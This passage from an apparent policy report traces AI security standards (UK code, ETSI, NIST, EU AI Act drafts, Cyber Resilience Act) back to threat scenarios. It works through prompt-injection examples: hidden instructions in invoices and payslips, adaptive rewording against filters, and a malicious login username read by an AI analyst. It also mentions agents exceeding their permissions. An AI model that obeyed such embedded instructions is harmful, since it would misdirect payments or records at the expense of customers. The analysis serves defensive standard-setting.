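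Limiting the assistant's rights would stop the attack as written, so the rationale has to explain why the bank needs anything else. Suppliers sometimes change banks, and there has to be a process for updating their records. The group will look for that process, and the telephone call protects it. Separating instructions from documents keeps the assistant from following orders in an invoice, but the call is still necessary because the invoice can contain a false account number.

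The separation itself is harder to justify once the other two requirements are in place. The best reason for it is that an attacker could use hidden text to request something other than money, such as a copy of the customer's payment history. But that is a different threat, and the drafters should add it to the list.

Tracing can also expose requirements that address no listed threat. Suppose the draft required banks to encrypt stored copies of the AI model. No threat on the list involves theft of the model, so the drafters would have to delete the requirement or add the threat. If the list included an invoice that traps the assistant in an endless loop and delays everyone's wages, none of the three requirements would help. The drafters would need to add a time limit for each invoice and a way to pay wages without the assistant.

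The quantitative model of the scenario gives an idea of what the telephone call is worth. Suppose the call catches nine out of ten of the forged batches that would otherwise pass the bank's checks, which cuts the invented probability of passing from 0.05 to 0.005. With ten times as many attempts, the result is

400 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.1 successes a year

If each successful attack costs €200,000, the expected loss is €20,000 a year with the call and €200,000 without it. The requirement would therefore keep the loss at its original level despite a tenfold increase in attacks.

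Calling the supplier to confirm a new account number only works if employees make the call. If they skip it half the time, the probability of the loss is 0.0275 and the expected loss is €110,000. Under the Common Criteria, a drafter could treat employees as part of the product's operational environment and assume they are careful, and no evaluator would test that assumption. A bank regulator shouldn't accept it, since people who approve many payments stop reading them. The regulator could instead require the software to enforce part of the check by hiding the new account number from the employee and holding the payment until the employee types in the number the supplier gave by phone.

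### From a British risk assessment to a European standard

The UK government has published most of the steps in a real derivation of a security standard from threat scenarios. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a risk assessment from Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, and Manchester Metropolitan University. The resulting report, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), draws on two literature reviews and interviews with two experts and five of Grant Thornton's clients. It lists about 30 weaknesses by phase of the AI system's life, explains how attackers could exploit each one, and includes 23 case studies of real incidents and research demonstrations.

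The researchers chose not to rank the weaknesses because they thought a ranking would be subjective and found no literature to base one on. They also treated each weakness separately, without considering how an attacker might combine them. The assessment is therefore closer to a threat catalogue than to a set of scenarios, and it doesn't help someone drafting a standard decide which requirements matter most.

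DSIT published a draft code of practice on the same day as the risk assessment, in May 2024. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* describes the draft as "based on" guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued with foreign partners in November 2023, while the risk assessment only "informed" it. So the drafters started from measures that security agencies already recommended. This is sensible, since the agencies know a lot about attacks, but it means outsiders cannot tell which threat led to which measure.

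After the consultation, DSIT published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which sets out 13 principles, each with more detailed provisions. DSIT then took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which turned the principles into a technical specification with 72 trackable items (ETSI, 2025). A revised version became a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

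| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Security agencies publish guidelines |
| May 2024 | DSIT publishes the risk assessment and a draft code |
| January 2025 | DSIT publishes the final code |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes the specification, TS 104 223 |
| December 2025 | ETSI adopts the European standard, EN 304 223 |
| September 2026 | Deadline for national standards bodies to adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones |

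Turning a specification into a European standard matters mainly because national standards bodies have to adopt European standards. Firms can still choose whether to follow them. A European standard gives a presumption of conformity with EU law only if it is a harmonised standard.

### Two threats and their provisions

The assessment lists injected instructions under poor checking of inputs. One of its case studies, which closely resembles the false invoice, describes how a malicious website could take over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and steal the conversation history.

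Three provisions of the code correspond roughly to the bank's three requirements. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of granting them. They must check and clean data and inputs when designing the model. If they rely on human oversight to control a risk, they must build and maintain technical measures that make the oversight effective. ETSI kept all three provisions in its standard almost word for word.

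But a bank could follow these provisions and still be deceived by the false invoice. It could argue that its assistant needs to edit supplier records because customers bought it to do that work. It could clean its inputs while designing the system and still receive a malicious invoice a year later. Cleaning also works best on attacks with a recognisable form, and a hidden sentence in ordinary English may look much like the rest of the invoice. The standard mentions prompt injection only in its introduction. Its threat-modelling provision lists data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about training data as examples of attacks to address.

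The link between scenario and requirement is closer for data poisoning. The assessment warns that attackers can corrupt training data or its labels. The code explains that developers who use public data may not discover the poisoning until after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to record where they got the data and how they used it, and recommends recording the web address and time of collection. If someone later reports that a website was poisoned on a certain day, the developer can check whether the model was trained on it. ETSI repeats this reasoning in the standard, making the provision one of the few that state both the threat and how the control helps.

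Record-keeping is a weak control against poisoning because records help only after someone discovers the attack, and only with data from public sources. For tampering with a finished model, the code relies on a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The assessment describes one such case, in which researchers altered an open-source model to give false information and uploaded it to Hugging Face. A hash can show that nobody has changed a file since its publisher released it, but it gives no protection if the publisher is the attacker.

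Some of the connection between threats and provisions was lost during the consultation. The draft code required developers to document attackers' motivations and the possible attack routes that matched them, which is close to requiring threat scenarios. The final code has no such provision. The draft also required effective non-AI safeguards around the model's outputs, such as the software that releases the bank's payments. The final code instead recommends that developers and operators build in a way for humans to oversee the system.

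The nearest thing to a rationale is in a companion document, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which lists related threats next to each provision. Readers can use these lists to check whether each provision addresses a threat, but the guide doesn't start from the weaknesses in the assessment and show that a provision addresses each one. Some of the threats are also just the absence of the control, and any requirement could be justified that way. For example, the guide pairs the provision on audit trails with the threat that a lack of audit trails could make changes untraceable.

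The guide is much better on permissions. It warns that an AI system's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker may influence them. It suggests asking what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose. It also suggests showing a security specialist the full list of connections and permissions and asking what harm they could do. A bank that followed this advice would probably notice that its assistant can edit the same records that the payment software trusts.

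### The American route

NIST starts from its large catalogue of security and privacy controls for US government systems, and uses overlays to select and adapt those controls for a particular kind of system. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for five uses of AI: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the development of AI.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is broader than the overlays. It explains how the outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework apply to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. At the end of 2025, neither the overlays nor the profile was final.

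An overlay for single agents could suit the payments assistant better than ETSI's baseline, because its drafters would know from the start that the system has tools and permissions. Government agencies also have procedures for assessing the controls in the catalogue, whereas the British guide left verification to a later document. But drafters who begin with a catalogue of conventional controls will tend to find uses for those controls. They are likely to think of access rights and logs but could easily overlook the need to separate instructions from documents, a problem that is much milder in ordinary software. A set of scenarios would be a good check for omissions in the overlay.

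### Auditing what the documents cover

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) examined three AI governance documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers independently read the documents and noted every recommendation that could weaken security if a firm implemented it as written. They then compared notes, discarded the concerns they couldn't agree on, and had four industry experts check the results.

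One analysis identified 136 concerns and sorted them by cause: data that attackers could reach, unenforceable controls, processes without enough instructions, and ambiguous wording. By its measures, NIST's framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the ICO's toolkit left 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved.

These percentages are shares of the problems that the researchers themselves found, so they don't show what proportion of real threats the documents miss. The researchers agreed closely on whether a passage raised a concern (0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but those agreement scores don't cover how serious each concern was. They rated seriousness by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by a severity from 1 to 4, so these ratings have the usual weaknesses of a risk matrix.

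The choice of documents also makes the results look worse. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the ICO's toolkit and the EU's list were never meant to be security standards. They audited these documents because, they say, firms use them that way. If so, the finding is a fair warning to those firms, but it is weaker evidence about documents written for security, such as ETSI's standard.

Reading line by line works well for finding badly worded passages but is less suited to finding threats a document never mentions. An audit based on the Common Criteria would start from a list of threats and look for the provision that addresses each one. An auditor could check ETSI's standard this way against the 30 or so weaknesses in the British assessment, and the result would be much easier to dispute or repeat than a severity score.

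*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and specialists from AI companies, government and civil society. It also calls for technical standards that provide measurable security baselines. "Cannot edit supplier records" would be such a baseline, unlike "required for functionality". The paper adds that cost, difficulties with distribution and integration, and a lack of staff can delay the adoption of available fixes.

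The participants ranked rules for what AI agents may do third in importance, and methods for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. Standards in general were not in the top ten. Specifications for high-quality red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The participants apparently cared more about specific permissions and tests than about another general framework.

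These rankings warrant some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and helped design the interviews and the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit if governments adopted the recommendations. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers check for bias. The case for measurable requirements doesn't depend on the authors' motives, but a regulator might want a second opinion on how much outside testing to require.

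### Whether a control works against an attacker who adapts

Tracing every threat to a control doesn't show that the controls work. The Common Criteria therefore separate two kinds of requirement. Functional requirements describe what the product does about the threats. Assurance requirements describe how evaluators gain confidence that it does so, for example by studying the design, searching for weaknesses and attacking the product themselves. The two can be mismatched, and the Common Criteria give the example of a specification that lists very capable attackers but requires little or no search for weaknesses.

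Such a mismatch is especially dangerous for AI systems, because an attacker can reword a failed instruction and try again. Suppose a bank's filter catches 99 out of 100 test invoices with hidden text. If the criminal group tries 100 different wordings, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A real attacker would probably do better, since each failure reveals something about the filter. Once a wording works, the group can send it to every customer whose bank uses the same filter. The 99% score is therefore accurate for the test invoices but overstates how safe the bank is.

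The limit on the assistant's permissions doesn't have this problem. However the group words its instructions, the assistant's account has no right to edit supplier records. To get around the limit, the group has to find a flaw in the software that enforces the permissions, or deceive a person. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to prefer such limits to filters wherever the limits let the assistant do its job.

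The group can also adapt to the telephone call. It could ring the customer a month in advance, use a cloned voice to pose as the supplier, and ask the employee to update the telephone number on file. The later call to confirm the new account would then go to the criminals. The rationale would still look complete because it lists a requirement for every threat. To keep the probability at 0.005, the bank would have to protect changes of telephone number as carefully as changes of account.

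A standard could require different evidence for each control. For permissions, an evaluator can inspect the access rights and try to exceed them. Testing a filter requires people who know how it works and are allowed to revise their attacks after each failure. For the telephone call, evaluators need to send trial forgeries to real employees without warning.

The ETSI standard requires developers to put every system through a security assessment before release. It also recommends independent testers with relevant skills and new tests after major updates. But its testing provisions don't require testers to adapt their attacks to the defences, so a developer could meet them with a fixed set of old attacks.

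### Standards that take years

The British assessment stopped collecting literature in February 2024. National bodies had until the end of September 2026, almost 32 months later, to adopt the standard that followed. In the last 20 of those months, after DSIT published its final code, the provisions on permissions, oversight and poisoned data gained a higher status, but their text hardly changed, and the standard doesn't mention AI agents. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would have grown about nineteenfold in those 20 months.

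Its defenders could reply that it doesn't have to. The rule that an AI system should have only the permissions it needs applies equally to agents and chatbots, and new attacks don't make it wrong. On this view, the standard should state stable outcomes and leave the details to guidance that changes more often. The British documents already work partly this way. Sotiropoulos discusses agents and refers readers to ATLAS and other catalogues for fuller and more recent lists of attacks. DSIT promised in its *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025) to update the code and the guide in line with ETSI's versions.

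This is a good answer for permissions, but wording often stays stable because it is vague. The draft code called for firms to review their security training on AI at least every six months. The final code replaced this with "regularly", which can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk, according to the guide. A firm can also meet a provision without following the guide's examples, so updating the guide does not oblige anyone to respond to a new attack. Madhavan and colleagues would probably count many outcome-based provisions as ambiguous, and they recommend more specific and enforceable controls.

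Drafters can require an outcome that is stable and precise enough to establish when a firm has failed to meet it. For the payments assistant, the required outcome could be that no content from outside the bank may cause a payment to an account the customer has not confirmed. This would apply to hidden white text, an instruction inside a picture, or a recorded voice message. A binding annex could list the current attack methods, the tests a bank must run and the results it must achieve. The regulator would revise the annex on a fixed schedule, and sooner after an event such as a new class of incident.

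An annex helps only if the regulator can change it faster than the main text. The binding annex in the UN's vehicle regulation has already fallen behind on AI. Faster changes also give more power to the committee members who make them, and many people with the right expertise work for companies that sell tests or controls. The regulator could limit their influence by publishing a short rationale for each new entry, with the threat, the evidence and the requirement it supports.

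Firms also need time to respond. A bank can run a new set of test invoices within days, but it may need months to rebuild the software that releases its payments. The annex could therefore give each entry its own deadline. If the attack is already under way elsewhere, the annex could also require banks to switch off the affected function in the meantime.

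## Threat analysis in the EU's AI and product-security law

The EU's AI Act contains no threat scenarios, but Article 15(5) has a short list of attacks that high-risk AI systems must withstand. Some high-risk systems are safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices. Others make or support decisions in sensitive areas, including recruitment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure and credit. A system that scores loan applicants is high-risk, but the bank's payments assistant probably isn't, because preparing invoices for payment isn't on the Act's list of sensitive uses.

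Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the firm that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks continuously while the system is in use. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and repeat these steps as experience accumulates. Article 15(5) adds that the system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

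### What a provider has to infer

Suppose a firm sells banks a system that reads loan applications, including payslips and employers' letters, and scores each applicant. Article 15(5) lists five problems that the firm's measures must address where appropriate.

| Problem in Article 15(5) | How it might affect the credit-scoring system |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A dishonest broker gets false repayment records into the training data, so that the broker's clients look reliable |
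| Model poisoning | The firm builds its system on a downloaded model that someone has tampered with |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An applicant alters a payslip in a way that a clerk would overlook but that raises the score |
| Confidentiality attacks | A competitor submits thousands of invented applications and uses the scores to copy the model |
| Model flaws | The model gives high scores to applicants who leave the box for existing debts blank |

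The provider has to work out everything in the right-hand column. The Act gives the type of attack but not the attacker, entry point, later steps or victim, and it doesn't specify how capable an attacker the system must withstand. The last item, a model flaw, is a vulnerability rather than an attack, so the provider also has to imagine who would exploit it.

The words "where appropriate" also let the provider decide which items matter. The UN's vehicle regulation is stricter because manufacturers must consider every threat on its list. Under the AI Act, a provider that trained its own model from scratch could reasonably disregard model poisoning. It could also decide that nobody would bother to poison its data, and an authority that disagreed would need its own threat scenario to explain why.

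The list of attacks in Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not name prompt injection. An applicant could, for example, add white text to a payslip instructing the system to record an income of €9,000 a month. Such text probably counts as an input designed to make the model err, which the list does cover, but a provider thinking only of image classifiers might test for altered pixels and overlook hidden text.

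The provider also can't reuse a bank's ratings, because Article 9 concerns harm to people. Suppose payslip fraud costs the bank €30,000 a year, while poisoned data makes the system refuse 500 creditworthy applicants with foreign names, at almost no cost to the bank. A bank that rated its own losses would deal with the fraud first, but the provider would have to prioritise the poisoned data because it causes discrimination. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that existing international standards also tend to focus on protecting the objectives of organisations that use AI.

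For Article 15, the JRC expects standards to set out technical and organisational measures that achieve a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. It expects some of these measures to come from existing standards such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which covers information security in general. For Article 9, it expects documented evidence that the provider has identified and addressed all relevant foreseeable risks, and tests that show whether the measures work. It doesn't expect standards to prescribe measures for every system. A provider would therefore still have to study its own system to choose a particular control against a threat such as data poisoning, and writing scenarios is an obvious way to do that.

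Evidence covering *all* the relevant foreseeable risks is hard to produce, given how many threats the student teams missed in the STRIDE experiments. A provider can document how it searched, but that doesn't prove it found every risk.

### How a standard gets legal force

Harmonised standards are meant to make these duties more specific. The Commission formally requests them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI writes a draft, and national standards bodies collect comments on it in a public enquiry. The national bodies normally vote on the final text. After publication, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only after this citation. A provider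 may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show another way that it meets the law.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025. A timeline from the Council of the European Union gives the new deadline as August 2026, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary by the Parliament's research service, gives August 2025. The Council's date is more plausible, since August 2025 would have left only two months, but most of the standards were not finished by either date.

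The delay was one reason legislators postponed the duties themselves. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk systems in sensitive areas apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

One harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is now in force. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard supporting the Act. The Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it doesn't specify which attacks a system must withstand. A week after the decision took effect, the other standards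 were still under development, including the drafts on cybersecurity (prEN 18282) and risk management (prEN 18228).

The quality management standard went from enquiry to citation in less than a year, since its enquiry had not yet begun on 23 October 2025. The cybersecurity draft entered its enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. At the same pace, the Commission would cite it by about May 2027, giving providers seven months to adapt before the first duties apply. This estimate is probably optimistic, because experts are more likely to disagree about defences against attacks on AI than about quality management.

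### What the two drafts contain

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is structured much like the derivation in the Common Criteria. The provider starts with the system's circumstances, including its assets and how people will use it. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, links them to each other and to measures, and decides which risks are relevant. After that, it selects the measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems in Article 15(5). "Control" here covers only measures that limit the consequences of an attack, a narrower meaning than in most security writing.

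The draft goes somewhat further than the Act. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data the system looks up while running, so it would cover a false entry in a database that the credit-scoring system consults. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection. But it gives threats specific to generative AI only about a page, without the five-part treatment, compared with about two pages for data poisoning. For a system that reads applicants' letters, hidden instructions may well be a more likely attack than data poisoning.

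The draft's section on testing has clauses on red-teaming and on how much testers should assume an attacker knows. Both would help show whether a filter withstands an attacker who studies it. If a technique in the draft is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a field that changes quickly, but the standard's strictness will depend on who reads the justifications.

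The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. If an intruder steals an engineer's password and uses it to corrupt the training data, those standards cover the theft, while the AI standard covers the corruption. A provider that analysed the two steps separately could miss that a login control would prevent the corruption, whereas a scenario would show both steps together.

The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), does use scenarios. It requires the provider to identify hazards, "risk scenarios" and hazardous situations, and an annex gives examples that lead from a hazard to a harm. The cybersecurity draft is designed to feed its results into this process. In principle, the provider could write a complete threat scenario by combining the attack from the cybersecurity draft with the harm from the risk management draft. This depends largely on the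 provider's security team working with the people who assess harm to applicants.

The risk management draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. Two providers could follow the same procedure, and one could accept a system that obeys hidden text in one payslip out of a hundred while the other accepts only one in ten thousand. The cybersecurity draft is intended to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate and includes a clause on acceptance criteria for tests, so it may narrow this gap for attacks.

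### Unclear terms and private drafters

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a legal analysis of Article 15, identifies four problems. The Act doesn't clearly separate the legal terms "robustness" and "cybersecurity" from what machine-learning researchers mean by them. It regulates whole systems, although most of the research concerns models. It requires accuracy without explaining its role in measuring robustness and cybersecurity. It also doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance.

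Nolte and colleagues read the Act as distinguishing robustness from cybersecurity by intent. Robustness, in Article 15(4), means resilience to errors and faults, while cybersecurity means resilience to deliberate attacks. Suppose a smudge on a payslip makes a credit-scoring system read €1,900 as €7,900. This is a robustness failure if the applicant spilled coffee on the paper, and a cybersecurity failure if they made the smudge on purpose. The same check for implausible salaries would catch both, but the provider may have to analyse the failure twice and will often not know which kind occurred.

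The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 has no such division, and its definition of a cyber threat includes accidents. Yet the AI Act accepts certificates issued under the Cybersecurity Act as evidence that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Nolte and colleagues expect this to create ambiguity. They also note that a certificate counts only for the requirements it covers, which should prevent the worst outcome, where a system passes because of an irrelevant certificate.

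Because of the division by intent, the cybersecurity list also omits AI agents that exceed their permissions without a malicious outsider behind them. Article 9 still covers this risk if the agent is part of a high-risk system, but someone has to identify it without help from the list.

The draft standards address some of these criticisms. The risk management draft defines a life cycle as running from conception to retirement, and the cybersecurity draft treats the model as one part of a system that also includes data processing and interfaces. These definitions will help engineers, but they would not bind a court interpreting the Act.

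A more political objection is that private bodies decide how much protection people get. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates the committees writing the AI standards. It also complained to the European Commission that CEN and CENELEC publish neither minutes nor participant lists and bind participants to confidentiality. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and that all participants must follow the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, which includes this principle.

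That reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, since a code of conduct doesn't let outsiders see who argued for a weaker requirement. Better replies are that the Commission called in its request for measures to help small firms and civil society take part, that the public enquiry is open to everyone with an interest, and that the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. Industry also employs many of the people who know how to attack and defend AI systems, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards.

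However, the enquiry may have less influence on the standard than usual. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI standard could skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then deal with any comments in the next version. If the cybersecurity draft takes this route, the first version will not cover an attack missing from the draft, even if someone pointed it out during the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary and plan to start on the next version immediately after publication.

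Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint had some success. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, asks the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, but it leaves the committees and their drafts in place.

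More transparency alone would not settle how much protection is enough. Legislators required an "appropriate" level, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to make the requirements concrete, and the risk management draft lets the provider set the acceptable level. This delegation is defensible because no single number could suit both a credit-scoring system and a surgical robot. But regulators could set minimum results for particular scenarios. For credit scoring, they could require that hidden text in a payslip never change the recorded income in a thousand attempts by testers who adapt their wording.

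### A security product under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices more generally. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 2026, and the essential security requirements apply from December 2027. Standards for this law are also only starting to appear. The first came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

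*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how six engineers prepared one product for the Act. The product is software that monitors customers' computers for attacks, sold by Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus. A language model reads the alerts and chooses a response, which software on the customer's computers then carries out.

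The team divided the product into four parts and looked for threats in each. It used STRIDE for data flows through the dashboard and the central manager, OWASP's top ten web application risks for the internet-facing parts, and ATT&CK techniques for the software on customers' computers. It then matched the threats to duties in the Act.

| Part of the product | Examples of threats | Duties in the Act |
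|---|---|---|
| Dashboard and gateway | Broken login checks, misuse of the programming interface | Prevent unauthorised access, keep data confidential |
| Central manager | Altered logs, detection rules corrupted through a supplier | Protect the integrity of data, handle vulnerabilities |
| AI analyst | Unsafe autonomous actions, model drift, escalation of privileges, prompt manipulation | Minimise negative impact, meet the manufacturer's general duties |
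| Software on customers' computers | Stolen credentials, spread through the response channel | Limit the openings for attack, reduce the impact of incidents |

Koutidis and colleagues report that none of the three methods covered the threats to the AI analyst. They took those threats from the AI section of the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security measures. The finding is a useful warning to firms that rely on their usual checklists, but it depends a good deal on which checklists the team chose. OWASP's separate list for language models and MITRE's ATLAS both cover prompt injection. STRIDE's category for elevation of privilege could also have led the team to ask what happens when an outsider's text contains instructions for the analyst.

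Threats and duties match least closely for the AI analyst. The duty to minimise negative impact concerns the availability of services on other devices and networks, so it applies if the analyst wrongly disconnects a customer's server, but not if an attacker manipulates the analyst into ignoring an intrusion.

Examining each part separately can also hide an attack that passes through several parts. An attacker could try to log in using an instruction to disconnect the payroll server as the username. The manager would record the failed login and raise an alert, the AI analyst would read the username, and the software on the server would carry out the instruction. That software runs only approved commands, but disconnecting a computer may well be one of them. The table lists the elements of this scenario in separate rows.

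The team identified 30 risks and matched them to 65 controls. Only four of the risks concerned AI and autonomous operation, but they needed 14 controls, as many as any other area. The evidence for these controls also differed. A screenshot may be enough to show that the product requires a second login step, but the evidence required for the AI analyst included logs of its decisions, records of human approval, a test of the off switch and a plan for reversing its actions.

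Most of the gaps were in paperwork. The team usually had a control in place but had not approved the policy behind it or filed the evidence. The team also rehearsed the duty to warn the authorities within 24 hours, using a made-up case in which attackers were already exploiting a vulnerability. Only one person had an account for the reporting portal, and the team had no template for telling customers and no procedure for legal approval. The team fixed all three problems within a week. The rehearsal was a small scenario test, and it uncovered problems that no list of technical threats would have shown.

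The company assessed its own product on a compliance platform whose code it also publishes, and no outside auditor checked the result. Koutidis and colleagues say that matching controls to legal duties shows preparation but doesn't guarantee conformity. It also doesn't show that the controls would stop an attack.

### Regulatory sandboxes

An authority could watch such an attack in a regulatory sandbox under the AI Act, where a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time before release, following a plan agreed with the authority. The authority advises on risks and afterwards writes a report that the provider can use as evidence of compliance. A provider that follows the plan and the advice in good faith doesn't face fines under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it remains liable for damage to other people. Under the Act, sandboxes should also help develop tests for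 several qualities, including cybersecurity.

Sandboxes aren't limited to high-risk systems, so the bank could test its payments assistant in one. It would connect the assistant to copies of supplier records and to dummy accounts. Testers would then send a thousand invoices with hidden instructions and record how far each one got. Suppose the assistant followed the instructions in 100 of them but changed no records because it lacked permission. The authority would learn that the limit on permissions had worked, and the bank could use the measured 10% rate in its model of the false-invoice attack.

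An authority could test a draft cybersecurity standard in the same way, by sending the invoices to two assistants that complied with it. If one of them paid the criminals, the drafters would know that a requirement was missing or too weak. This would be the most useful version of Vernon De Mars's proposal to try out AI security standards in sandboxes.

Some steps are hard to reproduce. Employees who know they are in a test, for example, will probably be more careful about calling the supplier. The results also hold only for the model version the testers attacked, and firms that volunteer may be better prepared than most.

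Each member state should have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. The first high-risk duties apply only four months after that, so in countries that wait until the deadline, few providers will have time to finish a test and fix the problems it reveals before they have to comply.

### The Commission's action plan

In July 2026 the European Commission set out its wider response in a communication, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. It calls for firms to assess and mitigate data and model poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection in line with the AI Act. This suggests that the Commission reads prompt injection into the Act's duties, but a communication doesn't bind providers or courts.

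The plan also argues that the EU's existing laws, if implemented effectively, can cope with changes in technology and threats. This argument is reasonable for Article 15's general duty of resilience, which would cover an attack nobody has named yet. But the duty doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and providers don't yet have a cybersecurity standard to implement.

In its plan, the Commission asks financial firms and operators of critical services to expect larger and more frequent attacks as attackers use AI, and to install security fixes faster. It cites AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles within months. The plan doesn't describe particular attackers or the steps they would take, so it can't establish how quickly these organisations need to install fixes. A scenario that included those details could help establish this. If criminals with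 an AI system need two days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and a bank takes 30 days to install the fix, the bank is exposed for 28 days. A supervisor could then judge whether a seven-day limit was worth the cost and disruption.

The plan provides for ENISA guidance on protection against AI-powered threats, a testing platform by the end of 2026, and an EU capacity to evaluate AI models in 2027. The platform will let operators try out AI for defence on simulated networks, and the Commission states explicitly that it is not meant to check compliance with the AI Act. The evaluation capacity will cover the risks of general-purpose models, whose developers have a separate code of practice. Neither is designed to test whether a product such as the credit-scoring system can withstand an attack.

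## Scenario duties for developers of frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models get a more explicit instruction to write threat scenarios than the provider of a credit-scoring system, which has to infer from the AI Act that it should write them. The Act requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that arise from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers who sign the code to write scenarios for each systemic risk and to use them in deciding whether to release a model.

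### From a risk to a release decision

Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, using a longer list of examples that includes major accidents and threats to democracy.

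The developer then writes scenarios for each risk. The code's one sentence on this step calls for scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and level of detail, and its glossary defines a scenario only as one in which the risk might materialise. A signatory could therefore write a scenario without an attacker or a victim. At the next stage, the developer builds a risk model that traces the pathways from the AI model to the harm. Samwald and colleagues note that many people call this threat modelling.

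Next, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The code accepts anything from a label such as "moderate" to a probability distribution. It also accepts risk matrices, which Cox found can rank risks incorrectly. Finally, the developer compares the result with tiers it has set in advance. The tiers must describe measurable capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model can do. The developer adds a safety margin and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add controls and repeat the assessment, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

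Suppose a developer writes a scenario in which a criminal who can't program uses its model to encrypt a hospital's records. The developer sets a tier that the model reaches if novices using it can complete the whole attack on a test network within a week. In the test, the novices get stuck halfway, so the developer releases the model. If the scenario had involved five experienced criminals with their own software, they might have completed the attack with the same model. The code requires testers to get at least as much out of a model as the attackers in the scenario could, so the choice of attacker affects every later step. It also requires state-of-the-art testing methods whatever the scenario, which limits how much a developer can gain by imagining a weak attacker.

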